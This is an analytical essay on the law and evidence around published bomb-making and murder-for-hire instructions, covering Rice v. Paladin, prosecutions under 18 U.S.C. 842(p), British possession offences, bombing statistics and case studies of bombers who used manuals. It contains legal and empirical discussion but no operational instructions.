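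Kent Greenawalt, a law professor whom the Department quoted at length, considered it a greater restriction to silence people who don't want their information used for a crime than to silence those who do. He warned that people with no such wish may become nervous about speaking whenever there is a modest chance of misuse. The Department answered that a rule against supplying a customer whose criminal purpose is known leaves the seller free to deal with everyone else. It advised against a looser rule covering anyone with "reasonable cause to believe" in a criminal purpose, since a publisher might then worry about suspicious people in his audience. Even so, it described the constitutionality of the knowledge requirement as "far from certain".

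### Hit Man

While the Department was writing, a lawsuit in Maryland was testing the hardest question, about publishers and unknown readers. The suit concerned *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*, a 130-page guide to contract killing that Paladin Press published in 1983 under the pseudonym Rex Feral. Lund, Paladin's owner, later told *60 Minutes* that the book began as a crime novel by a Florida housewife and was turned into a manual to suit Paladin's customers.

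On March 3, 1993, James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor, and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders. Trevor's father, Lawrence Horn, had hired him. Trevor was quadriplegic, and the $2 million settlement for his injuries would pass to his father if both Trevor and his mother died. Perry had bought *Hit Man* from Paladin by mail order, and a copy later turned up in his apartment. Luttig (1997), in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.*, listed well over a dozen points at which the crime matched the book, from finding a client through a trusted acquaintance to getting rid of the evidence. Some of these, such as taking a motel room near the victims' home, would fit plenty of criminals who had never read a manual, but others were specific enough to leave little doubt that Perry had followed the book. The matches do not show whether he would have failed without it, and the families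 did not have to settle that question to sue.

The victims' relatives argued that Paladin had aided and abetted the murders. Paladin wanted a quick ruling that the First Amendment protected it whatever its motives, so it stipulated to damaging facts, meaning that it accepted them for the purposes of that ruling. It stipulated that it had marketed the book to attract and assist criminals, as well as crime writers, police officers, criminologists and people who only fantasize about crime. It also stipulated that it had "intended and had knowledge" that criminals would use the book to plan and carry out murder for hire, and that it had assisted Perry in these murders.

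Paladin's gamble worked at first. In late August 1996 a federal court in Greenbelt, Maryland, dismissed the suit on the ground that the First Amendment protected the book, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *'Hit man manual' publisher wins dismissal in murder case* (1996). The judge accepted Paladin's argument that by "intended" it had meant only that it knew some readers would misuse the book, as Stephen King might expect some reader to misuse one of his novels. The US Department of Justice said in its report to Congress that the judge had made a mistake, because even on Paladin's reading of the word, the court should have asked whether the company also had the purpose of helping murderers.

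The families appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states, and the Department urged the court to rule for them. On November 10, 1997, all three judges did. Luttig's opinion held that the First Amendment does not protect a publisher from a suit for aiding and abetting, at least when his specific purpose is to assist crime and his help goes beyond abstract advocacy. Luttig cited the Department's report to support the view that help with a crime need not be imminent to be punishable. He also relied on a 1982 case in which a man had advertised instructions for making an illegal drug and mailed them to a customer for $10. Luttig called that case "indistinguishable in principle", although the question there was whether the police had grounds for a search.

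Luttig ruled mainly on the ground that *Brandenburg*'s imminence test does not apply to people who knowingly assist a crime. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Hit Man Manual* summarizes the ruling as a finding that the book prepared people for imminent lawless action. This makes the ruling sound like an ordinary application of *Brandenburg*, even though the book had been on sale for ten years when Perry used it.

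The ruling alarmed other publishers, and a group of news organizations had filed a brief in the case. Luttig tried to reassure people who address large general audiences by accepting that the First Amendment might forbid courts to hold them liable merely because they foresaw or knew that someone could misuse what they said. Paladin was different because it had conceded its purpose in stipulations. Reason's *Free Speech Takes a Hit* suggested that these may have "aided and abetted the judges". That is a fair point, because a publisher that admitted nothing would have left the families to prove its state of mind from the text and the advertising, and no jury ever decided whether those would have been enough.

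The Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal in 1998, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reported, which left the ruling in place but did not mean the Court approved it. In May 1999, shortly before the trial, Paladin settled for several million dollars, which its insurer paid, and took *Hit Man* off the market. Copies were soon circulating on the internet. The settlement punished the publisher and ended the sale of the book, but it could not take the instructions out of circulation, just as Powell could not withdraw the *Cookbook*.

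Prosecutors still cite the case. In October 2025 the government asked a federal judge in Virginia to read long passages from it to the jury in Peter Stinson's trial. *Defendant's Objection to the Government's Proposed First Amendment Instruction* (2025) called the proposed instruction misleading and confusing.

### Four examples under Section 842(p)

Congress enacted Section 842(p) three months after the Paladin settlement, and the two parts of the offense closely follow the Department's reasoning. The law applies to companies as well as individuals, and it covers distribution "by any means", which the Congressional Research Service interpreted to include the internet. A distributor can be guilty even if nobody builds or explodes anything.

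An encyclopedia publisher who prints an article on explosives commits no offense, even if he is quite sure that some reader will eventually misuse it, because he doesn't want that to happen and doesn't know who the reader will be. But a librarian who hands the same volume to a man who has just said he is going to blow up the federal courthouse knows what he intends. In principle the law covers her, even though the article is harmless in anyone else's hands.

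The law is least likely to cover the kind of page that had worried Congress most, a bomb-making file posted anonymously and without comment. Prosecutors cannot meet the knowledge requirement, because the person who posts the file doesn't know who will read it. They must therefore prove intent, and the file alone is little evidence of that. Anonymity makes this harder, since the police must find him before they can look for messages in which he explained his purpose. A disclaimer would not necessarily protect him. If the file describes devices useful only for killing people, a jury could infer his intent, though he could reply that he meant to entertain or inform his readers.

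Someone who posts instructions together with a call to attack is much more exposed to prosecution. *Brandenburg* protects the call on its own, but prosecutors may use it as evidence of why he supplied the instructions. Without the instructions, he would probably be safe from conviction. *United States v. Al-Timimi* (Wynn, 2026) shows how far this protection extends. Five days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Ali Al-Timimi, a lecturer at an Islamic center in Virginia, told a group of young men to leave the United States and "join the mujahideen", and recommended the training camps of a militant group in Pakistan. Several went and trained with weapons including rocket-propelled grenades, although none reached a battlefield. A jury convicted Al-Timimi, and in 2005 a judge sentenced him to life in prison. In January 2026 the Fourth Circuit threw out all his remaining convictions. According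 to the digest in Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Criminal* (2026), the court found that he had set no time frame, given no details of how to act, and encouraged the men without helping them commit any crime. His advice on what to do if the authorities stopped them at the airport was too general to count as help.

The last example is a reply to someone who has announced a plan, like the message Litt and Tuerkheimer disagreed about in 1995. Section 842(p) makes such a reply a crime if the sender believes the announcement. The sender need not share that person's aim, and would be guilty even if he sent a file that anyone could download.

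### The people prosecuted

The first well-known defendant was Sherman Austin, a young anarchist in Los Angeles. His website, Raise the Fist, hosted a guide for protesters, written by someone else, that included some crude instructions for explosives. FBI agents searched his home in January 2002, and he later pleaded guilty to distributing the information with the intent that readers use it for a federal crime of violence. In August 2003 a judge sentenced him to a year in prison, more than the prosecutors had recommended. Austin's supporters pointed out that similar material was available all over the internet and that the guide's author faced no charge, but neither fact is a defense under the law. Because Austin pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide what he had wanted his readers to do, so his case is poor evidence of how easily a prosecutor can prove intent against the owner of a public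 website.

The trial of Rod Coronado is better evidence. Coronado had served a prison sentence for an arson attack connected with a campaign against the fur industry, the kind of crime that Robert Bennett had asked Feinstein about in 1997. At a public talk in San Diego in 2003, an audience member asked him how he had made his incendiary device, and he explained. The government charged him under the intent requirement. In 2007 the jury failed to reach a verdict. Prosecutors could not persuade all twelve jurors that he had meant his listeners to copy him, even though he was a convicted arsonist speaking to a sympathetic crowd. Coronado then pleaded guilty rather than face another trial, and was sentenced to a year and a day.

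An undercover agent can avoid this difficulty by announcing a criminal plan and waiting for a reply. In 2019 Jarrett Smith, an American soldier stationed in Kansas, gave bomb-making advice online to an undercover FBI agent who had talked of attacking a politician in Texas. Smith pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 30 months in prison.

*United States v. Arthur*, decided on appeal in December 2025, shows the method in more detail. According to Agee (2025), Christopher Arthur ran a North Carolina company called Tackleberry Solutions, which sold manuals and videos on fighting off "a tyrannical government". One manual covered homemade explosives and included a warning that some of the methods might be highly illegal. In June 2020 one of Arthur's customers, Joshua Blessed, was involved in a fatal incident. Agents who searched his home in Virginia found six of Arthur's manuals and fourteen live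 pipe bombs identical to those the manuals described.

This was about as strong a link between a publication and real bombs as prosecutors could hope for, but the charge under Section 842(p) was based on a lesson Arthur gave an FBI informant, not on the manuals. The FBI sent the informant, known as Buckshot, to ask Arthur for training. When they met, Buckshot said that federal agents had been to his house and would probably return, and that he wanted to be ready. Arthur spent the next three hours teaching him how to defend the house with explosives and other weapons, and charged him for the lesson. The jury heard a recording of the meeting and took two hours to convict Arthur on every count, including eight for illegal weapons and explosives that agents had found at his home. The judge sentenced him to 25 years, with the maximum of 20 for the teaching and another five for one of the weapons.

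On appeal Arthur argued that the knowledge provision was overbroad, meaning that it would punish so much protected speech by other people that no court should enforce it against anyone. He did not claim that the First Amendment protected what he had told Buckshot. Two of the three judges rejected his argument. Agee reasoned that the knowledge requirement limits the law to teachers who know what their pupil intends, and that most of the speech the law covers is part of a crime. Judge Roger Gregory dissented, partly because he thought the definitions of the weapons gave the provision a wide reach. The definitions are broad; "explosive," for example, includes gunpowder and fire bombs.

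The ruling binds only the courts of one region, and it covers only the knowledge requirement, not the intent requirement under which Austin and Coronado were charged. It is also in slight tension with the *Al-Timimi* decision, which different judges of the same court issued five weeks later. Wynn described the exception for speech that helps a crime as one for speech that *intentionally* facilitates it. The knowledge requirement goes further, because it also covers a teacher who knows what his pupil plans but would rather he did nothing. The Justice Department had identified the same weakness in 1997. This weakness made no practical difference to Arthur, who had offered to help design and build the defenses himself.

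The law requires the teacher to know that his pupil intends a violent crime. The informants in these undercover cases intended no such crime, and ordinarily nobody can know something that isn't true. Arthur didn't raise this problem on appeal, where his only two issues were the overbreadth claim and the length of his sentence. A court might answer that a teacher who is convinced of his pupil's intention is as guilty as one who happens to be right.

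Prosecutions under Section 842(p) seem to have been uncommon. When the Fourth Circuit ruled on Arthur's challenge, 26 years after Congress passed the law, it was considering the question for the first time. Even a rarely used law may deter people, and the government often has other charges available. But the known cases do not look much like the problem Congress described. Senators had talked about anonymous files and 13-year-olds, while the longest sentence went to a man convicted for a private lesson he gave in person, which he could have given before people shared instructions online.

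### Punishing the reader in Britain

Britain instead made it a crime to have the manual. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 applies to anyone who collects, records or possesses information "of a kind likely to be useful" to a terrorist. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person planned an attack or wanted anyone else to carry one out. In 2019 Parliament extended the offense to people who only view such material online, and raised the maximum sentence from 10 years to 15. A reasonable excuse is a defense, and the law now names journalism and academic research as examples.

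Read literally, the offense could cover a train timetable, because a timetable would be useful to someone planning to bomb a train. In *R v G*, decided in 2009, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the offense covers only information that by its nature is meant to give practical help to terrorists and so calls for an explanation. The defendant must also know what kind of information he has. But the judges confirmed that he need not have a terrorist purpose, and they took a strict view of excuses. G, a mentally ill prisoner, said he had collected the material to provoke his guards, and the court did not accept this as a reasonable excuse.

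Much therefore depends on what a jury thinks of the reader. Josh Walker, a student who had fought against the Islamic State group in Syria, went on trial in 2017 over a partial copy of *The Anarchist Cookbook*. He said he had used it for a university society's role-playing game, and the jury acquitted him. In 2021, a jury convicted Ben John, a student in Leicester with a large collection of far-right material, over a similar text. The judge suspended his prison sentence and told him to read Jane Austen and Dickens. The Court of Appeal decided that this was too lenient and sent him to prison for two years.

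Neither man could have been charged under Section 842(p) for having the book, because the American law doesn't apply to readers. British law is also harder on distributors. Under the Terrorism Act 2006, someone who circulates a terrorist publication may be guilty if he is merely reckless about its effect, so the law comes closer to covering the careless teacher whom Biden wanted to jail. British police can also act on what they find on a suspect's computer before he has done or said anything that reveals a plan. But this means the law can imprison people who were curious, unwell or showing off, and juries have to distinguish them from people who were dangerous.

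## What official case reviews and bombing counts show

To convict someone under Section 842(p), a prosecutor must prove what the distributor intended or knew, but not that the instructions made anyone more dangerous. The trials therefore provide little evidence about whether the spread of manuals led to more bombings. The Justice Department had tried to answer that question in its 1997 study, using police files on individual bombers and yearly counts of bombings.

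### The 1997 case review

Investigators at the FBI and ATF reviewed their files on known bomb-makers and judged whether those people had probably used published information. The US Department of Justice reported the results as a series of examples and one statistic. According to ATF, between 1985 and June 1996, investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings recovered literature that the suspects had got from the internet.

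Most of the examples concerned print. People connected with the 1993 World Trade Center bombing had manuals copied from American books. Two men linked to some 18 bank robberies in the Midwest kept a library on guerrilla methods, although the bombs the robbers showed at the banks were fakes. The Department also cited eight federal court rulings from 1985 to 1995. In four, the bombers simply had bomb-making books or instructions. In the other four, the bomber had read, bought or used such a text, but one of these texts was a Marine Corps training manual, and another bomber had consulted books available at a police academy library. The Department traced only one named case to the internet. In August 1996, two boys, aged 11 and 14, in North Attleboro, Massachusetts, were badly burned in a kitchen while trying to follow instructions they had found online.

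The Department acknowledged that in some cases it had no hard evidence that the owner of a manual had used it, but it considered possession "strong circumstantial evidence". An owner may have already known how to build the bomb, or may never have opened the manual. The inference is much stronger if the device matches an unusual design in the manual, or if the suspect says he used it. The Department had several cases with evidence this strong. The boys in North Attleboro were following instructions when they were burned, the bomber with the Marine Corps manual had built his device from it, and a couple in Oklahoma followed a manual when they began making a bomb in 1995. A suspect in Topeka, Kansas, whose devices resembled the bomb that had killed a federal judge, admitted that he had worked from an article in *Reader's Digest*, a family magazine of the kind that no version of the Feinstein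 amendment targeted.

Judging how much possession matters also requires knowing how many people own manuals and never build anything. *The Anarchist Cookbook* alone may have reached two million copies, while American police recorded about 3,000 bombings and attempts in the worst year of the period. Nearly all of the book's owners must therefore have been harmless, even if many bombers owned it. The number of bombers who had no bomb-making literature also matters, but the Department did not say in the body of its report how many files investigators had searched without finding any such literature.

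Possession can also understate use, because someone who read a page on a school computer might have left nothing at home for the police to find. And even a suspect who did use a file from the internet might have managed just as well with a library book, in which case the file gave him no uplift.

The Department's conclusions were stronger than this evidence justified. It wrote that bomb-making literature "may play a significant role" in helping criminals, then reported that the FBI and ATF expected such instructions to "continue to play a significant role", which assumed that they already did. *Report on Bombmaking Information on the Internet*, a summary in the files of the White House's Domestic Policy Council, repeated the figure of 34 cases but left out the word "circumstantial" and gave readers no way to judge whether 34 was a lot. McCullagh was more skeptical, quoting the figure as part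 of what the Department "alleges".

### How large a share is 34?

The FBI's yearly counts for 1985 to 1995 add up to 20,528 bombings and attempts, including firebombings. They appear in *Bombing incidents known to police*, a table in the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics, a yearly compilation of federal data. Dividing 34 by that total gives 0.17 percent, or about one in 600. ATF's figures for the same years, in the Sourcebook's *Explosives incidents*, add up to 22,853, which gives 0.15 percent. Both totals stop six months before the case review did, so the true percentages would be slightly lower.

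However, this badly understates how often bombers had internet literature, because police can find it only when they have a suspect and search his belongings. The table below shows how large the undercount could be. The first row uses the recorded figures, and each later row adds one more assumption. The assumptions are invented for illustration, since nobody measured the actual values.

| Assumption added | Cases with internet literature | Bombings | Share |
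|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 20,528 | 0.17% |
| Police searched a suspect's belongings in one bombing in ten | 34 | 2,053 | 1.7% |
| They recorded internet literature in only one in five of the searches where it was present | 170 | 2,053 | 8.3% |
| All of these cases happened in 1993–1995 | 170 | 872 | 19% |

The last assumption is plausible because few people had internet access in the 1980s. On these numbers, nearly a fifth of bombers in the mid-1990s would have had instructions from the internet.

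Unreported bombings could instead lower the figure. If police never heard about half of all bombings, the total doubles and the simple share falls to 0.08 percent, though some of the unreported bombers presumably had downloaded instructions too. The share of bombings that happened *because* of the internet must also be smaller than the share in which the bomber had something from it. The 34 cases are therefore compatible with the internet having played either a negligible or a substantial role.

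The closest modern figure is no more helpful. ATF's *2025 Explosives Incident Report* lists 8,523 recoveries of explosives, devices and related items nationwide that year, of which only 17 were of bomb-making information. But the categories add up exactly to the total, so each recovery appears under a single heading. If officers find a manual next to a pipe bomb, they probably record only the pipe bomb.

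### A rise that began before the web

The Justice Department also cited an FBI survey in which bombings increased "almost four-fold", from 803 in 1984 to 3,163 in 1994. The FBI had not tried in the survey to relate this increase to the availability of instructions, so the Department admitted it had "no empirical data" on how much of the increase, if any, the instructions had caused.

The timing suggests that the web caused very little of the rise. The FBI's count had already reached 2,989 in 1992, so 93 percent of the rise came before 1993, when the Mosaic browser made the web easy for ordinary people to use. Bulletin boards and Usenet are harder to rule out because they already carried bomb-making texts in those years, although far fewer people used them than later used the web.

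Part of the rise probably came from changes in how the FBI counted. In 1988 its Bomb Data Center took over the count from its general crime statistics program. According to notes in the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics, the FBI had previously excluded hoaxes, accidental explosions and recovered devices from its tables, but from 1990 it excluded only bomb threats and offenses such as the illegal use of fireworks.

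In 1991 the FBI's total rose by 58 percent, from 1,582 to 2,499. ATF listed hoaxes, accidents and recoveries separately, so its figures for bombings and attempts are a useful check on the FBI's. They rose by only 21 percent that year, from 2,062 to 2,490. Much of the FBI's increase therefore seems to come from fuller counting of incidents that ATF already knew about. From 1992 the two agencies' totals are identical, so one can no longer be used to check the other.

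By ATF's count, bombings rose 3.2-fold between 1984 and 1994. That is still a large increase, and changes at the FBI can't explain it. But 1984 was an unusually quiet year. The FBI had recorded 2,074 bombings and attempts in 1975, and the 1994 total was only 53 percent higher.

The 1970s also show how misleading it can be to compare the number of bombings with the spread of a manual. *The Anarchist Cookbook* went on sale in 1971, and in its summary for 1977 the FBI reported that bombings had fallen by a third since 1973. That fall is not evidence that the book prevented bombings, because the politics of the period had changed, along with much else. For the same reason, the counts are not enough to blame the internet for the rise in bombings around 1990, or to infer from the later fall that online instructions were harmless.

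### The fall after 1994

Recorded bombings fell 19 percent in 1995 and continued to decline for most of the next decade. The count rose 4 percent to 2,300 in 1998, according to the FBI Bomb Data Center's *1998 Bombing Incidents* (2002). It then fell 22 percent to 1,797 in 1999, according to the center's *1999 Bombing Incidents General Information Bulletin 99-1* (2003). The later figures come from the United States Bomb Data Center, which ATF runs.

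The bombing counts don't use a single definition across the whole period. The FBI's headline figures included failed attempts and firebombs, while ATF's recent figures cover only explosions, so the table below gives both measures where they exist.

| Year | Bombings and attempts, including firebombs | Completed explosive bombings only |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 803 | 518 |
| 1994 | 3,163 | 1,916 |
| 1995 | 2,577 | 1,562 |
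| 1999 | 1,797 | not given |
| 2004 | 1,028 | 655 |
| 2006 | 706 | 476 |
| 2019 | not given | 251 |
| 2024 | not given | 353 |
| 2025 | not given | 254 |

Meanwhile, the share of American adults using the internet rose from 14 percent in 1995 to about half in 2000 and more than 90 percent in the early 2020s, according to Pew Research Center surveys. Completed explosive bombings were 87 percent lower in 2025 than in 1994.

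Some of that fall may be due to poor records. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Arson and Explosives Intelligence Databases* (2004) examined how the FBI and ATF collected their figures. In the three years before the audit, the FBI received about 900 bombing reports a year and ATF about 700. The auditors interviewed officials at 48 agencies, 33 of them state or local. Of those 33, ten reported bombings only to the FBI, five only to ATF, 15 to both and three to neither. Most of the 15 did not send every report to both. One agency thought that incidents involving a "domestic crackpot" belonged with ATF and those involving a "domestic terrorist" with the FBI.

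The auditors also found errors in 9.8 percent of the FBI entries they tested, compared with about one percent at ATF. In August 2003, the FBI had at least 770 incident reports more than four years old that nobody had entered into the database. That backlog is larger than the drop between 1998 and 1999, which was 503 incidents. Some of the missing reports surely concerned other years, or hoaxes and recovered devices instead of bombings, but there are enough of them to make the drop uncertain. In August 2004, the attorney general ordered the agencies to combine their databases under ATF.

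The newer figures also have problems. Federal agencies must report bombings to ATF, but state and local police can choose whether to. The number of agencies contributing to the system fell from 2,529 in ATF's *2019 Explosives Incident Report* to 2,332 in the *2020 Explosives Incident Report*. Since 2021, ATF's annual figures have also included incidents that officials found in the news and other open sources. Recorded deaths in explosions of all kinds, including accidents, rose from 13 to 27 that year.

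The change of sources may also have raised the bombing count, which was 251 in 2019 and 381 in 2021. But 24/7 Wall St.'s *How Many Bombings Your State Had Last Year* (2022) reported that the 2021 count was 12 percent lower than the 2020 count, so the added sources probably don't account for the whole increase.

Even consecutive reports do not always agree. ATF's *2024 Explosives Incident Report* gives 353 bombings, and the 2025 report gives 254. That is a fall of 28 percent, but the 2025 report gives the fall as 15 percent. Either ATF revised the 2024 figure downward, or someone copied the percentage from the line about explosions of all kinds, which fell by 15 percent. ATF says the decline in total recorded incidents in 2025 may reflect less open-source reporting, changes in procedure or fewer incidents.

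Even so, most of the long decline is probably real, though its exact size is much less certain than its direction. If bad reporting explained the whole decline, the authorities would now be missing about seven of every eight bombings they would have recorded in 1994, even with news reports to help them. The current definition is also broader in one respect, because it includes fireworks used to cause damage or injury.

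### What the totals can't show

Bombings did not soar as the internet reached nearly every household. They should have if a lack of instructions had been the main thing holding would-be bombers back, so this is reasonably good evidence against the most alarming predictions of the 1990s.

But the totals could easily hide a smaller effect. Suppose online instructions had caused 50 additional bombings in 1995, more than ATF's case review found in over a decade. Those would have been 2 percent of the year's total, and the total had just changed by 19 percent for reasons nobody established. In 2025, 50 additional bombings would have been a fifth of the total, but still fewer than the difference between the published figures for 2024 and 2025.

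The decline had other possible causes. Most kinds of crime in the United States fell steeply after the early 1990s. After September 11, 2001, police and intelligence agencies put far more effort into stopping attacks, and some ingredients became harder to buy. Online instructions could have made bombings more common than they would otherwise have been, even as these changes drove the total down. To separate the effects, a researcher would need to compare something like two similar populations, only one of which had internet access. Almost no such comparison was possible in the United States by the time the count had fallen to a few hundred.

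A total also gives every bombing the same weight. In 1995 the FBI recorded 586 fewer bombings and attempts than in 1994, but deaths rose from 31 to 193 because 168 people died in Oklahoma City. In 1993 the World Trade Center bombing caused 1,042 of the year's 1,323 injuries and almost all the property damage. If instructions helped one more person carry out an attack on that scale, the yearly count would rise by only one.

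Terrorism accounted for less than one percent of these figures. The FBI counted almost 23,000 bombings and attempts from 1982 to 1995. *Terrorist incidents and preventions*, from the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics, lists 178 terrorist incidents in the same period, and some of those may not have involved bombs. Terrorist incidents fell from 51 in 1982 to none in 1994, while bombings rose to their peak that year.

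Researchers at the University of Maryland maintain the Global Terrorism Database, which separates political attacks from the rest and covers the whole world since 1970. It lacks most of 1993 because the original records were lost. Here too, it is hard to tell from a database of attacks how the attackers learned to make their bombs.

Terrorists also use other weapons, so a fall in bombings doesn't necessarily mean that the country is becoming safer. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), by the extremism research group ISD, counted 74 attacks and foiled plots linked to extremist movements, online radicalization or personal grievances. That was 27 percent more than in 2024, and deaths roughly quadrupled to 50. The number of bombings in ATF's report fell in 2025.

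Totals are perhaps least useful for measuring harm to young people who experiment with explosives. For 2004 to 2006, the United States Bomb Data Center separately listed premature explosions, meaning homemade devices that went off before anyone had placed them at a target. These 107 explosions killed 17 people and injured 124, more than the 1,596 completed explosive bombings in the same three years, which killed 11 and injured 108. The FBI Bomb Data Center's *Bomb Summary* for 1993 had counted premature explosions as ordinary bombings, so the older tables don't show whether premature explosions already hurt more people when senators were worrying about teenagers.

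The figures for 2004 to 2006 do not include the victims' ages or where they found instructions. ATF's current rules classify an explosion without criminal intent as an accident, so the bombing total would normally leave out a boy who hurts himself experimenting in a kitchen. If nobody calls the police, his injury may appear only in hospital records. The 2025 report counts injured suspects, whose number fell from 24 in 2021 to five in 2025, but that category won't include every child hurt while experimenting.

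The same limits apply to the years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ATF's *2023 Explosives Incident Report* gives 320 bombings, and the next two reports give 353 and 254. Someone looking for an effect of chatbots could have cited the 10 percent rise in 2024 or the larger fall in 2025, but neither change shows whether any bomber had asked a chatbot for help.

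## How people who learned from published instructions fared

Yearly counts of bombings don't record how each bomber learned to build the bomb. Court files and police searches sometimes show this, because investigators can compare what a suspect read with what he made. A few of the people in these files killed strangers. Most of the others hurt themselves, built bombs that failed, or attracted attention long before they were ready.

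### Deadly attacks

The South China Morning Post's *The do-it-yourself terrorist menace*, written after the 1996 Atlanta Olympics bombing, opens with an ordinary-looking young man in an internet café of the near future, drinking a cappuccino while he looks up how to build a bomb. David Copeland, a 22-year-old neo-Nazi, later did almost exactly that. According to The Independent's *Bomb-making advice easily available on the Internet*, he downloaded two bomb-making texts at a café in central London and took them home to study. Over thirteen days in April 1999 he planted nail bombs in Brixton, Brick Lane and a Soho pub popular with gay customers. All three exploded. The last killed three people, and several survivors lost legs.

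There is unusually good evidence of what Copeland read. According to the Court of Appeal's *Copeland, R. v* (2011), police searching his rented room found printouts of a bomb-making handbook that gave guidance on several features of the bombs he had built. He confessed at once, described how he had made all three, and said he had worked alone. He had belonged to a far-right party and then to a small neo-Nazi group, but there is no sign that anyone in either taught him about explosives.

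A text and some persistence were enough for Copeland. It is less clear whether he needed the internet. He told police he had been planning the attacks for three years, so he had time to look in a library. A campaigner against internet censorship told The Independent that a library or a school chemistry textbook held the same information. This is doubtful for the textbook, since knowing some chemistry is far from knowing how to build a bomb. It is more plausible for the library, but nobody can know whether Copeland would have made the effort to go to one.

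The record is less clear for the Boston Marathon bombing of April 15, 2013, in which the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev killed three people and injured more than 260. The US Department of Justice (2013) alleged that before the attack Dzhokhar had downloaded the first issue of *Inspire*, an English-language online magazine published by al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen. That issue, from the summer of 2010, contained detailed bomb-making instructions, according to the indictment. The Columbian reported that prosecutors did not allege any direct contact with extremists overseas.

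A year later, the prosecutors sounded less sure that reading instructions had been enough. They wrote in a court filing that the bombs would have been difficult for the brothers to make "without training or assistance from others", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tsarnaevs may have had help in Boston Marathon attack, prosecutors say* (2014). Investigators had also found no significant traces of explosive powder at the brothers' homes, which Time reported as another reason to suspect they had help.

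Prosecutors wrote that filing to defend the FBI's decision to question the wounded Dzhokhar in the hospital without first telling him his rights, which agents may do if they fear an immediate danger to the public. They therefore had a reason to stress how likely accomplices had seemed at the time, and they did not say whether they still believed there were any. Nobody has publicly identified a helper since. Tamerlan spent about half of 2012 in Dagestan, a Russian republic with an active insurgency, but investigators have not shown that he trained there. The brothers had the text and very probably used it, but Copeland's case is better evidence that a text alone can be enough.

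### Failures, burns and early arrests

Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold attacked Columbine High School ten days before Copeland's last bomb. Although the attack is remembered as a shooting, they had planned it mainly as a bombing. They left two large bombs in the cafeteria, timed for lunch, when several hundred students would be there. Both bombs failed, and all thirteen murder victims died of gunshot wounds. Some of the pair's smaller devices did explode. They had prepared for about a year, but had practiced only with bombs smaller than those in the cafeteria.

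It is harder to say what the Columbine attackers had read. The Los Angeles Times linked the massacre to online instructions but did not name a text. The best-documented connection to the internet is Harris's own website, where he boasted about bombs the two had made. The parents of a fellow student reported the site to the sheriff's office in 1998, and an investigator drafted a request for a search warrant, but nobody took it to a judge. Columbine shows that motivated amateurs can fail at a large device after months of work, but it is poor evidence about the quality of any particular manual because it is unclear what they had read.

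The clearest case of injury is still that of the two boys burned in North Attleboro, whom the US Department of Justice cited when it warned that such texts might encourage "youthful experimentation". Adults experiment too. The Crown Prosecution Service in England prosecuted a man named Whittaker after police found explosive mixtures and a manual in the sheds in his mother's garden. He told officers he was "just a nerdy kid doing science". Neighbors had heard loud bangs, and paramedics had once come to the house after he hurt himself. Another man, Haydon, caused an explosion at his family's home. According to The Herald, police found instructions on his laptop, evidence that he had bought chemicals online, and a search for the penalty for possessing explosives illegally. Haydon's browsing history is much stronger evidence that he used online sources than Whittaker's manual is that he did.

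Other readers raised suspicion and were caught before they could attack anyone. Andrew Ibrahim, a student in Bristol who had taught himself to make explosives from the internet, asked a teacher which bacteria could kill people. Bristol24/7 reports that the teacher told the college's managers. Later, a member of the city's Muslim community noticed burns on Ibrahim's hands and arms and reported him. Police arrested him in 2008 and found explosives in his flat. In 2011, a chemical supplier called the FBI about a suspicious order from Khalid Aldawsari, a Saudi student in Texas who had collected bomb-making instructions and a list of possible targets. He is now serving a life sentence.

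Ray and Cecilia Lampley started making a bomb from a manual in Oklahoma in 1995. According to the US Department of Justice, Ray Lampley found that he also needed a component he didn't have, and he turned to a second book for help with it. The FBI arrested the couple and an accomplice before they could attack their targets, the offices of civil rights organizations. In Birmingham, England, police arrested a man named Abedin in November 2000. The Independent reported that he had used a "terrorists' handbook" as a guide and that the jury heard no evidence of what he meant to attack.

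### What a text leaves out

The political scientist Michael Kenney (2010) has offered the best-known explanation for why so many of these people failed. In *Beyond the Internet*, he distinguished between two kinds of knowledge. *Techne* is technical knowledge that a manual can convey, because it can be broken down into explicit steps and is the same everywhere. *Mētis* is practical skill that people gain by doing something repeatedly in a particular place. It is close to what other writers call tacit knowledge, but broader, because Kenney includes street smarts such as knowing how to rent a flat or buy supplies without arousing suspicion.

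Kenney did five months of fieldwork in Britain and Spain, interviewing many militants, including former Guantánamo detainees, and dozens of police officers and intelligence analysts. He checked their accounts against court documents and news reports. His main example, in the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), compares two British plots. In July 2005 four men, whom he calls petty criminals, killed 52 people and themselves on London's trains and a bus. Two years later a group that included medical doctors and an engineer left car bombs in central London and then drove a burning car into Glasgow's airport. Their education did not make up for their lack of skill. When a court sentenced one of the doctors, The World (2008) reported that mistakes he made in assembling the two London bombs had kept them from exploding.

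The two groups also differed in their training. Two of the 2005 bombers had trained in Pakistan, and the inquest later heard that somebody there had phoned their leader repeatedly in the weeks before the attack, probably with advice about the bombs. Kenney treats this training as an addition to the local knowledge the men already had, but it could just as well have been decisive. If so, the lesson of 2005 and 2007 is that having a teacher matters, and some people now fear that a chatbot could fill that role.

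Kenney's account of practice is more convincing. Would-be bombers can become competent only through practice, which is noisy, smelly and hard to hide. He found that militants who worried about surveillance put off live practice until the last day of training, which kept them safer but left them less skilled. Ibrahim's burns, Whittaker's loud bangs and Harris's website fit this pattern. However, the Columbine case shows that exposure is useful only if somebody acts on it.

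Kenney asked mostly about people, while Stenersen (2008), in *The Internet*, examined the material itself to see whether al-Qaeda had turned the web into a "virtual training camp", as some experts were claiming. The largest collection of manuals she examined contained about 300 Arabic documents, or some 10,000 pages, and its home page had recorded more than 390,000 visits by April 2007. One enthusiast could account for hundreds of those visits, but the total is still vastly larger than the number of attacks that anyone has connected to the collection.

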